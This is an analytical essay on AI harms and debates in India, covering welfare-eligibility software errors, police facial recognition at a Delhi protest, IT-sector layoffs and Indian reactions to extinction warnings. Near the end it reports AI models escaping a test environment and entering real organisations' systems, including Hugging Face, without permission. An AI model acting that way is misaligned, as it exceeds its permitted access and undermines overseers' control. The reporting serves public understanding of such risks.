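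The software compares a face on camera with stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. Delhi Police told the Foundation in 2022 that they treat anything above 80% as a positive match, according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*. They gave no reason for choosing that number. Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* points out that The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, mistook the threshold for an accuracy rate. A score of 80% doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

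The size of the database matters as much as the threshold. If the software confuses two different people once in every million comparisons, checking a passer-by against 20,000 photographs carries about a 2% chance of a false match. With 350,000 photographs, the chance is about 30%. The error rate here is only an illustration, but both database sizes come from published accounts of the Delhi system, collected in The News Minute's *Delhi Police’s AI surveillance network and why it’s under scrutiny*. A newspaper investigation in 2019 also found that police had compiled a separate set of photographs of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" from footage of protests.

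In July 2026 police installed four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits of Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site. A youth movement called the Cockroach Janta Party was leading a student demonstration there over leaked exam papers. The units scanned faces in real time and alerted officers to anyone in the police database, according to *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026). Police said they were looking for wanted criminals who might exploit the protest.

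They later told the Supreme Court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July, Bar and Bench's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reported. The court quashed every police case arising from the protests but allowed the government to proceed against those 2,873. Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* reported that a later check of police, jail and court records for 205 of them found that at least 25 had been in Delhi prisons on the dates the system placed them at the protest.

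That is 12% of the people checked. The rate may not hold for all 2,873, because people facing serious charges are more likely to be in jail and the 205 may have included an unusually high number of them. But prison records can expose only one kind of mistake, since someone who was at home that week would have no such proof.

Jain reports in *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal* that the police told the court they take no action on a match alone, and that officers then verify whether the person was present. This is a reasonable answer to the errors, since a competent officer should discover that a suspect was in prison. But the 2,873 figure that the police gave the country's highest court included at least 25 impossible matches.

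Their answer on surveillance is weaker. The Solicitor General, the government's lawyer, said that facial recognition "only captures hardened criminals", according to LiveLaw's *Pleas Against Police Action During CJP Student Protests* (2026). But the software has to scan every protester who passes to find those in the database, even if the police may well discard the faces that match nobody. A student who fears ending up in a police file may stay at home even if the system works perfectly.

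The technology is also useful. Police in North Delhi credited it with helping them arrest at least 70 people accused of theft and snatching between September and November 2024, Patriot reported.

### Distrust of both optimism and extinction warnings

Cases like these help explain why many rights campaigners distrust official optimism about AI. In 2019 the Indian government's annual Economic Survey praised Samagra Vedika, although families in Hyderabad were already losing their rations. A finance ministry can measure savings more easily than the harm to families who go without food. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reports that Amnesty had a similar objection to the February 2026 summit, saying voluntary pledges were no substitute for enforceable rules.

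Extinction warnings can seem just as remote from these problems. The Foundation doesn't discuss them in its critique of the guidelines. The error that led Samagra Vedika to take away Bee's rations did not require advanced AI, and a safety test designed for frontier models would not have caught it. Those who warn of extinction also tend to look to governments for protection, while the Foundation worries mainly about what governments themselves do with AI. And if ministers and company founders spend their time on what AI may do in 20 years, for good or ill, people with a complaint today can find it harder to be heard.

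This is a good argument for dealing with present harms now, but it isn't evidence that catastrophic risks are small. The two causes need not compete, since an independent regulator with the power to inspect a system and stop its use could help with both.

### The government's reply

The government replies that existing statutes and sector regulators cover these harms, and that its guidelines don't permit unrestricted use of high-risk AI. Amal Mohanty, one of the guidelines' lead authors, told the German broadcaster DW that self-regulation and voluntary measures give developers more freedom to innovate than the European Union's detailed rules.

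Telangana's experience partly supports this, because courts there acted under existing law. Besides the Supreme Court's order, the state's High Court ruled in November 2023 that another woman, Maher Bee, was eligible for a ration card. Officials had turned her down over a car that the family didn't own and that her husband, whose left leg is paralysed, couldn't have driven.

But the Supreme Court's order came six years after the state began using the software, and Maher Bee had to wait until the state next issued cards. When it invited applications in January 2024, it used the same technology to vet them, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). The state government bought the software, ran it and decided the appeals, and welfare had no outside regulator like the Reserve Bank to supervise the software.

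Existing law offers even less protection in Delhi. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that any limit on privacy needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The Delhi police rely on an order they wrote themselves, dated 9 June 2022. According to BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest*, the order covers missing children, unclaimed bodies and serious crime, but not the scanning of a protest. The home ministry describes it more broadly, as allowing police to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals", which might cover what they did at Jantar Mantar. The 2022 law on identifying criminals lets police collect biometric data from people they have arrested, but has no provision for crowds.

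A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, has asked the Supreme Court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful gatherings until Parliament passes a law to regulate it, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). On 3 November the court formally sought a response to a challenge to facial surveillance at protest sites. *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* (Jain, 2026) reports that one judge asked what privacy a person can reasonably expect in a public place. The court may yet restrain the police on constitutional grounds, but the constitution did not protect the students in July.

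The government's reply fails in both cases, but that doesn't mean just any AI law would have done better. Telangana's officials could already overrule the software if they gave reasons, and they often deferred to it anyway, so a general duty of "human oversight" would have changed little. In July 2026, the Foundation and Masood's organisation, ASEEM, asked for a more specific rule requiring human review and a working complaints process before anyone loses a benefit. They were opposing a new "unified card", for which the state planned to use AI profiling and eliminate "human interface" in welfare, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026). The rule they proposed would have required officials to hear Bismillah Bee before stopping her grain.

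The European Union offers a model for restricting police use of live facial recognition without banning it completely. Police may use it to find suspects in crimes such as murder and rape, but a judge must approve each use in advance, according to The Reporters' Collective's *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India*. Delhi Police might have qualified, since they say they were looking for people with serious records, but they would have had to justify the scanning to a judge first.

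Either rule would work only if it applied to the government. India's 2023 data protection law exempts government agencies from asking for consent or giving notice when they process data for public order or crime prevention. An AI law with the same exemption would give protesters in Delhi no more protection than they have now.

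## Fears about jobs in IT services

Software workers fear that employers who used to hire engineers by the thousand will soon need far fewer. In the column *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, Aiyar (2026) argues that AI "takes over tasks first, and jobs follow". The tasks in the column, such as reading invoices and claims, drafting replies and writing code, make up much of what Indian outsourcing companies sell.

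### The TCS layoffs

On the evening of Sunday 27 July 2025, TCS emailed staff about layoffs. It planned to cut 12,261 jobs, or 2% of its workforce, mostly in middle and senior roles, according to SightsIn Plus' *TCS faces government scrutiny for workforce restructuring*. Business Today's *TCS summoned by Labour Ministry over mass layoffs, delay in onboarding hires* (2025) called the cut the biggest in the company's 50-year history.

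The loudest protest came from the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES), a union led by a lawyer, Harpreet Singh Saluja. *TCS layoffs* (Jaswal, 2025) reports that NITES complained to the labour ministry the next day, its third complaint about TCS in two weeks, and threatened a nationwide protest. The earlier two were about a delay in taking on 600 experienced recruits and new rules for staff "on the bench", meaning between client projects. People Matters' *TCS new policy triggers layoff concerns, IT union demands Labour Ministry probe* reports that about 78 employees had contacted the union about the bench rules and that others described their distress on Reddit.

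In a letter to the labour minister, Saluja called the cuts "a mass sacking dressed in corporate jargon". According to Daily Excelsior's *NITES writes to Labour Minister; says layoffs at TCS unethical*, the letter said that thousands of people with families and monthly loan payments would lose their livelihoods, and that other companies would follow if TCS faced no consequences. A second union, KITU in the southern state of Karnataka, filed an industrial dispute.

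The ministry summoned TCS for 1 August, but the dispute continued. Later in 2025 NITES told the chief minister of Maharashtra that TCS had pushed out nearly 2,500 people in Pune alone, creating "a climate of fear, anxiety, and hopelessness", according to Outlook Business' *TCS Layoffs*. TCS called this "inaccurate and purposefully mischievous". Storyboard18's *TCS refutes NITES' 'mass layoff' charge, calls it 'mischievous' 'inaccurate'* reported the company's claim that only a limited number of people had lost their jobs and that all had received the severance they were due. Pune's labour commissioner then summoned the company for 18 November. The summonses show officials took the complaints seriously, but they don't establish that the layoffs were illegal.

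It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the layoffs at TCS. OECD's *TCS Layoffs Signal AI-Driven Job Losses in India's Outsourcing Sector* (2025), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, reported that TCS blamed a skills mismatch, while outside experts blamed automation and thought the industry could lose up to 500,000 jobs. siliconindia's *TCS Summoned by Labour Ministry Over Layoffs, Onboarding Delays* (2025) reported that TCS itself had cited AI-driven restructuring and slow growth. The explanations overlap, since AI can change which skills a company needs and leave its staff without them.

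The layoffs at TCS became a symbol of AI job loss anyway. TCS was India's largest private employer, and many of those it dismissed had spent years working their way up. Their dismissal gave junior testers at smaller firms little reason to feel secure.

### Workers, students and families

Oracle, an American software company, laid off about 12,000 people in India in March 2026. Outlook India's *Slow Death of IT Sector Jobs* (2026) interviewed a 52-year-old who had worked there for 14 years and was now applying to at least five companies a day. He had caught himself snapping at his wife for no reason. A 25-year-old colleague, who had seen Oracle as a first step towards a secure future, learned she had been laid off when she checked her inbox before going to the gym.

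Unions say the harm extends to workers' families. According to People Matters, NITES said in its campaign against TCS that behind every case was "a family under stress, children's futures at risk".

Students worry that no one will hire them. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) says that the old formula of "study well, get a job" no longer guarantees prosperity. It recommends reconsidering manual and field jobs, which AI is less likely to replace, and the stigma attached to them. This advice may be economically sound, but it is hard to accept for parents who borrowed to pay for an engineering degree.

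Kunal Shah, founder of the financial app CRED, predicted in a post that AI might force new graduates to become entrepreneurs because there would be too few entry-level jobs. ThePrint's *India’s CEOs agree AI will transform jobs. They disagree on how* reports that the post drew nearly 500 replies. Another founder objected that a curious graduate with AI tools could be very valuable to an employer. Both could be right if companies want a few such graduates but no longer need the thousands they used to train.

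Fewer junior jobs could eventually hurt the companies too, because senior engineers mostly learned their trade on the routine work that AI now does. In CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026), industry experts say India might run short of experienced workers later if firms and universities don't do more to develop young ones.

### The Hindi and Malayalam press

Indian-language papers have covered the same fear. In September 2026 the Hindi daily Amar Ujala (2026) ran an explainer on whether AI was a warning sign for the IT sector. It said that companies could do more work with fewer employees, which was changing the industry's traditional business model and raising questions about earnings as well as jobs.

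In June, the business news site Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) reported on TCS's annual shareholders' meeting. Its chairman, N. Chandrasekaran, called AI a major opportunity and said the company planned no layoffs. But he expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to work alongside employees and reduce the need for mass hiring across the industry. The article ran in the market news, where it might reassure shareholders, but engineering students would have learned from its headline that TCS would recruit more slowly.

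Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI Impact On Jobs* (2026) explained an IIT Madras white paper, which argues that even where entry-level jobs survive, AI could change them by automating routine tasks and altering junior staff's responsibilities.

At least some politicians are paying attention to the threat to IT jobs, contrary to Aiyar's headline. Metro Vaartha (2026) reported on 3 December that V. P. Sajeendran, a Congress party member, raised AI's effect on IT jobs in the Kerala state assembly. The minister P. K. Kunhalikutty replied that the government would intervene if AI caused mass layoffs in the state's IT companies.

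### What business leaders tell workers

Zoho's co-founder, Sridhar Vembu, has given the bleakest advice. In February 2026 he said that people who write code for a living, himself included, should seriously consider other livelihoods. One of his reasons was that Anthropic had used its Claude model to build an entire C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run and is difficult even for skilled engineers to write. He offered the advice "with calm acceptance and embrace", according to Business Today's *‘I include myself’* (2026).

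Vembu thinks the outcome depends on who owns AI. If a few owners control it, they could charge everyone else for access and gain great power. If it becomes cheap and ordinary, like a digital watch, people could spend more time on family, music, festivals and faith, preferably in small rural communities like the one where he lives. ThePrint reports that he also suggested caring for children and the elderly, and farming for the love of it. In reply, one person asked whether it was hypocritical to steer young people towards "low value" jobs while earning dollars from global software sales. Others pointed out that musicians need paying audiences or patrons. Vembu partly addressed this by saying that rural poverty had to be dealt with first, but an engineer with a home loan is less able to wait for that than a wealthy founder.

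In 2023 Nithin Kamath, founder of the brokerage Zerodha, published an internal policy that the company would not fire anyone "just because we have implemented a new piece of technology" that made their job redundant. He argued that businesses with the financial freedom to do so should give the teams who built them time to adapt. The policy doesn't cover hiring, so Zerodha could still shrink by not replacing people who leave. The same policy would be much more expensive for TCS or Infosys, whose clients pay for the work of large teams and could stop paying when AI does it.

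Vijay Shekhar Sharma of the payments company Paytm said at the February summit that AI was "not about job loss" but about abundance. Inc42's *AI Can Upend Labour Market, Need Robust Institutions To Tackle It* reports that Paytm had already laid off staff and cited AI-led automation.

The heads of the large IT firms mostly predict new work, because their clients need help getting AI to function with old software, disordered data and strict legal duties. Infosys's Nandan Nilekani calls the distance between what models can do and what companies use them for a "deployment gap". Scroll.in reported that he told investors some old systems still depended on contractors in their seventies because nobody else understood them. Eastern Mirror's *Indian IT firms emerge as key partners for global AI labs* describes a report by the brokerage UBS that broadly supports the firms' prediction. OpenAI had said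 that businesses wanted its coding assistant faster than it could help them adopt it, and had turned to partners including Infosys and TCS.

Ashwin Venkatesan, an analyst at the advisory firm HFS Research, was less certain. He told Rest of World, whose article Scroll.in republished, that Indian firms usually come in after a consultancy such as McKinsey has defined the problem, which limits what they can charge. They could also put themselves out of business, because a firm that installs an agent to do the work of 500 offshore employees loses the fees it earned from their work. Even if the companies win this new work, they may give it to a few specialists, as Chandrasekaran's forecast of more opportunity and less mass hiring suggests.

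### Nilekani's warning of a backlash

Nilekani also thinks angry office workers could stop AI from spreading. At the February summit, he said blue-collar resentment had led to "the train wreck of globalisation" and white-collar resentment would do the same to AI, according to The Week's *Nandan Nilekani flags AI backlash risk calls diffusion of technology a necessity* (2026). He added that people would turn against AI if all they saw from it were deepfakes and higher electricity bills. His remedy was to "show profound, useful cases of AI", such as helping farmers earn more, according to Business Today's *'White-collar worker resentment could wreck AI'* (2026).

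The comparison with globalisation weakens his case for useful applications as a remedy. Globalisation brought cheaper goods to almost everyone in rich countries, but workers whose factories closed still resented it. Indian software engineers gained when American companies sent work abroad, and now they could be in the position of the people they replaced. Applications that improve farmers' harvests may well improve the wider public's opinion of AI, but they won't replace the engineers' lost income, and the white-collar workers he mentioned would want to benefit directly.

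### The Economic Surveys

India's finance ministry devoted a chapter of its January 2025 Economic Survey, prepared under Chief Economic Adviser V. Anantha Nageswaran, to AI and work. *Labour in the AI Era* argues that India is unusually exposed because it has more workers than jobs and depends heavily on services. The country needs about 7.85 million new non-farm jobs a year until 2030. Many of its IT workers do low-value tasks that companies can easily automate, and people who lose their jobs also spend less, which would hurt the rest of the economy. Since nobody knew how large the damage would be, the Survey's economists preferred to be "overprepared".

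The Survey also placed a duty on companies to introduce AI gradually and with sensitivity. If they did not, it said, public demand for intervention and compensation "will be irresistible", according to a Hindustan Times article carried by Magzter. The Survey attached no penalty to this duty, so it amounts to a warning that public pressure might lead the government to intervene in ways companies would like less.

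A year later the economists were less worried about the near future. The Economic Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* says that early evidence had tempered the most extreme predictions. It describes one of its sources, a 2025 paper by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, as finding only a minor difference in job prospects between occupations highly exposed to AI and those that are not. But the paper's main finding was a marked fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs. In August 2026 the same three economists put the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds at 19%. The omission matters because India's large IT firms built their workforces by hiring people of that age.

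The Survey's own analysis was more worrying. It covered American professional, business and information services from 2016 to mid-2025, allowing for wages, prices and interest rates. After December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, economic growth brought fewer additional jobs in these services than before. The analysis found no comparable change in the rest of the private sector. The Survey said this did not prove that AI was the cause, and office employers may also have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic.

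Storyboard18's *AI infrastructure risks pose threat to India’s IT job engine* (2026) reports a warning that foreign firms might no longer need Indian companies to handle their work, which could leave India's IT industry with much less to offer. It also reports a 10–20% likelihood of a worst case for the world economy, worse than the 2008 financial crisis.

### Remedies and objections

Nearly everyone supports retraining. Prime Minister Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that job loss was AI's "most feared disruption", but that technology changes the nature of work without making it disappear, so India should invest in new skills. The V. V. Giri National Labour Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on World of Work* quotes the passage. A few weeks before the speech, the government's economists had been less reassuring about history, noting that workers displaced in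 the first industrial revolution could take decades to find another livelihood.

In November 2026, Nasscom asked for a three-year government-funded scheme to help companies develop AI services and retrain their employees, according to Prokerala's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). Saluja said that month that giving people access to online courses, which companies often call retraining, is not real help. Employers should judge a programme by its results, he said, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News. Even good courses don't create vacancies, though, or stop a company from needing fewer employees.

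NITES accepts that companies may adopt AI, but wants them to disclose how many people they lay off because of it, give notice and pay fair severance. It has asked the government to bring Nasscom, employers and workers together to agree on rules. Disclosure is the weakest of these demands, because TCS attributed its cuts to skills and any company that had to report AI layoffs could do the same. A requirement to give notice and severance for every layoff, whatever the reason, would be harder to evade.

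The 2026 Economic Survey proposed an AI Economic Council to influence how fast companies adopt the technology. Officials and firms would draw up a ten-year plan showing which jobs AI will affect and where, according to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey 2025-26 Proposes Creation of AI Economic Council*. The Survey itself gives the main objection, that delaying AI to protect jobs could leave firms stuck with low productivity. An Indian council would also have no power over outsourcing clients in New York, who could buy the same AI agent from Accenture if TCS waited.

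A tax on the extra profit companies make by replacing workers could pay for compensation. The 2025 Survey, citing an International Monetary Fund paper, said that governments might be forced to impose one, but warned that it would "leave everyone worse off" and slow growth, according to Careers360's *India's labour market faces greater threat from AI*. Officials would also struggle to identify which profits came from replacing people. The Survey raised the possibility of a tax mainly to persuade companies to restrain themselves.

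Vembu raised a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as one way to share the wealth that AI might create without creating jobs. He expected some societies to choose it, others to keep people occupied with culture, sport and spirituality, and some to do both. The Economic Survey quotes the American legal scholar Eric Posner, who argues that no safety net is generous enough to prevent the alienation and political turmoil that permanent mass unemployment would cause. His argument is a reason to add other measures to a basic income rather than to reject it.

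### Why this fear gets so much attention

Job loss seems to be the AI risk Indians discuss most, although very few of them work in IT services. The risk gets this attention partly because IT workers write good English, spend their days online and have unions that send journalists letters they can quote. By contrast, the case of Bismillah Bee, the widow in Hyderabad who lost her rations because of a software error, became widely known only through the work of an investigative reporter.

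The jobs also matter to many people who don't hold them. Students in small towns, the parents paying their fees and the banks that lent them the money are counting on IT salaries that may not come.

Job loss is also an easy risk for powerful people to talk about. Ministers can promise training and executives can announce courses without admitting any wrongdoing. People who complain about facial recognition are accusing the police, so officials have more reason to avoid that subject.

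Layoffs were a political issue before most people connected them with AI. In March 2023, four members of Parliament asked the labour minister about "unethical and illegal layoffs" by big IT companies, according to the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Layoffs in Multinational and Indian Companies* (2023). Two years later, Saluja used the words "unethical" and "illegal" about TCS.

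## Why many Indian executives and commentators set extinction warnings aside

Worries about jobs also shaped how Indians answered the much larger warning of human extinction. It came mostly from the United States, and four public calls brought it into Indian newspapers:

| Date | Who made the call | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | More than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Elon Musk | A six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
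| May 2023 | AI scientists and company leaders | A global effort to reduce the risk of extinction, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2025 | Scientists, Nobel laureates and public figures from left and right | A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, with the support of Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis | Slower gains in capability, so that safety work can catch up |

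Few Indian commentators replied that AI was harmless. They tended to agree that it was dangerous and then name a different danger.

### Agency copy and opinion columns

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the March 2023 letter soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Profound Risks* (Fazili, 2023) explained it to readers of the fact-checking site BOOM on 30 March. The Wire reprinted the text, and ThePrint ran a Reuters report by Narayan, Hu and colleagues, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*. NDTV reported objections from Timnit Gebru, a researcher whose paper the letter cited, and from a co-author. Gebru said the paper warned against inflated claims about AI, and the co-author called the letter "just dripping with AI hype". Indian readers therefore got the warning and the case against it at almost the same time, and both came from abroad.

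Indian columnists soon related the subject to domestic concerns. In South First on 7 April, Sidharth Sreekumar's *ChatGPT and the pause before the storm* (2023) doubted the signatories' altruism but thought it sensible to pause and review. It then turned to service jobs, rules for private companies and the police's use of facial recognition. The title of Business Standard's *The race to make humans redundant* could equally describe an article about layoffs. In the Indian Express on 1 May, Mehta (2023) admitted struggling to find a way between the arguments, although the headline, *Why we can't 'pause' AI*, presented a pause as impossible.

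The May 2023 statement was a single 22-word sentence from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Its signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including India, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. ThePrint's report, *Mitigating risk of extinction from AI should be global priority*, came from the Indian agency ANI, which had taken the story from CNN. The same day, Pagad (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of 'risk of extinction from AI'* that critics were asking whether the threat was hype.

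A 3 June editorial in The Hindu, reproduced by the exam-preparation site Crack IAS (2023), called the statement "alarmist" and too simple for the complexity of human society. But it also supported policies that would let democratic institutions "slam the brakes on dangerous enterprises", and said the government should keep a public profile of AI risks and test risky models in controlled settings. Two days later, *If we're going to label AI an 'extinction risk'* (The Hindu, 2023), by a professor of AI, argued that anyone making such a claim should explain how extinction could happen.

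Indian outlets covered the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence as foreign news. Storyboard18's *Over 850 global leaders urge ban on 'AI Superintelligence’* (2025) and Business Today's *‘Father of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025) reported who had signed and why. The Sunday Guardian's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) used a Reuters story that led with the American broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The call later gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

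In *AI in education*, a Mint column published a week after the call, Anurag Behar (2025) accepted that AI posed "an existential threat to humankind", but thought the loss of people's ability to think was arguably more lethal. Behar wanted AI "contained in a cage, like nuclear energy". Behar's evidence came from schools and universities.

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that building AI too fast was "reckless". Hindustan Times published *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* (2026) and *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning* (2026) under world news. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026) came from the news agency ANI, and Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) came from the French agency AFP.

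Indian opinion pieces followed within days, and one made the usual reply in nearly the same words as an article from 2023. The earlier article, in The Wire Science, said that people should be concerned about the extinction statement, "but not for the reasons the signatories imagine". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), published by the news site Newslaundry, has the subtitle "We should – but not for the reasons they give". But Samrat X and Sharma added that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic, and a few other Indian writers accept the danger outright.

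A few dozen articles, nearly all in English, can show which arguments Indian readers came across, but not how many people each one persuaded or whether Hindi and Tamil papers treated the warnings differently.

### The open letter of April 2023

Within a week of the pause letter, Zoho's Sridhar Vembu signed a response with Rajiv Kumar, a former vice-chairman of NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the software think tank iSPIRT. In *India and AI* (Kumar, Vembu and Sharma, 2023), they wrote that powerful AI could have "potentially catastrophic" consequences for humanity. They called this an "existential question" that every nation, including India, had to answer.

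Their reasons were technical and still look sound. They pointed out that the people who build these models can't explain some of what the models do. They also said that earlier models only produced text, but newer ones could use tools, observe the results and change their behaviour, which could lead to something far more powerful than GPT-4. The AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 use tools and respond to the results in much this way.

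They also argued that the world could agree on limits for AI because it had already agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and, after scientists produced Dolly the sheep, to restrict cloning. The nuclear example is an odd choice for Indian authors. They described the agreement on non-proliferation as universal, but India has never signed the treaty, mainly because it let five countries keep their weapons while forbidding everyone else to acquire them.

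After opening with a danger to humanity, the letter turns to Indian development. It says AI could help India "pole-vault" over the usual stages of growth, but could also put millions of jobs at risk "almost overnight" and disrupt the social order. The letter does not quite endorse the six-month pause. It says India should use the time to draw up its own blueprint for getting the benefits of AI with as little disruption as possible, and ends by asking for a national debate on how AI could serve "our national goals" and the hopes of a young population.

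There was a sensible reason for this, since India had no frontier laboratory to pause but could prepare its workers. But the precedents cited in the letter were international agreements, and the letter did not propose what India should ask of other governments. The pause never happened, so the six months that the letter proposed using never came.

News outlets emphasised different aspects of the letter. Metro Vaartha led with the danger to humanity in *Eminent faces warn of catastrophic consequences of AI for humanity*. Inc42's *AI Could Be Potentially Catastrophic, Need Regulation To Tame It* presented it as a call for regulation and noted that Vembu wanted AI to be open so that nobody could monopolise it. ThePrint reported the proposed blueprint. Vembu also spoke to reporters in the southern town of Tenkasi on 3 April, and Outlook Business' *AI Can Pose A Threat To Programmers* (2023) focused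 on coders losing their jobs.

The letter had little visible effect. It gathered 749 supporters as an online petition, and the IT ministry announced the same week that it planned no AI law. Gizmodo's *India Says It Won't Regulate AI* (2023) contrasted the announcement with the experts' call for a pause a week earlier.

### The claim that the danger is speculative

R. Shashank Reddy, an analyst at Carnegie India, the Delhi centre of an American think tank, made this case years before ChatGPT. Responding to a public quarrel between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Reddy (2017) argued in *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?* that even the best systems could do only one task. AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human, could not have picked a cat out of a set of animal pictures without complete reprogramming. Musk's fears were about general intelligence, which was still theoretical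 and possibly decades away. Reddy therefore called the fear of a superintelligent system turning on humans in the near future "quite baseless", and told policymakers to worry about jobs, autonomous weapons and personal data.

Others made similar arguments. Prakash (2018), in *Is AI a danger to humanity?*, wanted researchers to give governments clear theories of harm, and said joblessness and discrimination needed urgent attention. In December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT's release, Sanyal and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put superintelligent machines about 40 to 50 years away.

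Carnegie published a fuller version of this argument in September 2023, though it came from a visiting fellow in Washington and was mostly about American policy. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that forecasts of superintelligence depended on more data and computing power continuing to produce better models, as they had recently. Developers might run out of good text, or investors might lose patience with the cost. Existing models invented facts and couldn't handle unfamiliar events, and fixing this might require methods that nobody had found.

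O'Shaughnessy also thought acting on a speculative danger had drawbacks. Officials have limited time, so working on superintelligence leaves them less for privacy and discrimination. Treating AI as a security matter also moves decisions into bodies such as the G7, which leave out civil society groups and less powerful countries. This exclusion matters to India, which is not a G7 member.

By late 2026 Reddy's main premise was false. The same model can write software, translate Tamil and describe a photograph of a cat. The trend could have stopped, as O'Shaughnessy said, but it didn't. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model could find previously unknown flaws in every major browser and operating system and combine them into more dangerous attacks, according to The Week's *Why India is running scared of Mythos* (2026). A model has to cope with unfamiliar problems to do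 that.

Models have also begun to do things that their makers did not intend. The journalist Mithun MK (2026) lists several cases in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its own models had entered real organisations' systems without permission.

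None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. The professor who wrote in The Hindu asked how it could happen, and a break-in at Hugging Face illustrates at most an early step. It is still fair to call the extinction forecast speculative, but not the more modest claim that developers can lose control of what their systems do.

The sceptics' dates are also less reassuring than they seem. Kumar, Vembu and Sharma gave India's median age as 29. If superintelligence takes until the 2060s, as Sanyal and Chakrabarti's estimate implies, someone who was 29 in 2023 would be around 70 when it arrives. People who made long forecasts just before ChatGPT also have particular reason to doubt their timing.

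### AI as a "normal technology"

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who did doctoral research at Princeton, presented a more careful argument on Carnegie India's podcast in July 2025. In *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), he compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change whole economies. Companies have to reorganise work, train people and satisfy regulators before a new technology makes much difference. Demand for radiologists, for example, has held up even though AI can read scans.

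He disagreed with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which advanced AI leads to catastrophe. He thought existing systems were not on course for general intelligence, and he argued that a capable system gains power in the world only when people and institutions choose to give it some. He advised building resilience through cybersecurity, protection for the unemployed and wider access to AI tools.

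This argument fits India, where people are often slow to use even free services such as Kisan Sarathi's advice for farmers. It also suits those who think India has more urgent problems. The economist Rajagopalan (2024) wrote that rich countries talked about the dangers of machine learning, while for India "the bigger and more pressing question concerns human learning". After the 2026 call for a slowdown, analysts similarly said that India wasn't yet pushing the frontier, so adopting AI widely and managing the consequences were more immediate concerns, according to CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026).

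But slow adoption protects a country only from the effects of its own use of AI. A bank in Mumbai that has never bought an AI model can still be attacked with one. Attackers using AI can work faster, hit more targets and rely on fewer skilled people, according to an Anthropic report cited by Mithun MK. India is more exposed than many countries because so many of its payments go through one system, UPI.

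The 2026 break-ins also complicate Kapoor's second point. Human decisions did matter, as he said they would, because people chose to build those agents and run the tests, but nobody chose to give the agents access to Hugging Face. His practical advice has held up better than his prediction about general intelligence, since better cybersecurity would help against both criminals and models that escape a test.

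### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some Indians suspect that the warnings protect the companies that issue them. Sam Altman gave them grounds for this on his June 2023 visit. Inc42's *AI An Existential Risk, Need Global Laws To Regulate The Space* reports that he called AI an existential risk and asked for global regulation. His own company was ahead of its competitors at the time, and he had already proposed an inspectorate for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, was unimpressed, and said that India had smart brains too and "our own views on how AI should have guardrails", according to The Quint's *How ChatGPT Boss Sam Altman's India Visit Went*.

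The crude form of the accusation doesn't fit what Altman said. He said the rules should cover major players such as Google and OpenAI and leave smaller companies alone. O'Shaughnessy described subtler advantages. If companies need a licence to train an advanced model, a large firm can afford the process and a small or open-source developer may not. Warnings about future models can also draw attention away from current ones. The safety commitments that American companies made to the White House in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any that then existed.

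India's worry is that a slowdown would preserve everyone's current position in the AI race. Mithun MK, who supports a temporary pause, insists that it must not help American and Chinese companies keep their lead. India objected to the nuclear treaty for much the same reason. India now also has a small stake in Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model. A limit based on model size could restrict Sarvam, but one based on tested capability, which Mithun MK prefers, probably wouldn't for some time.

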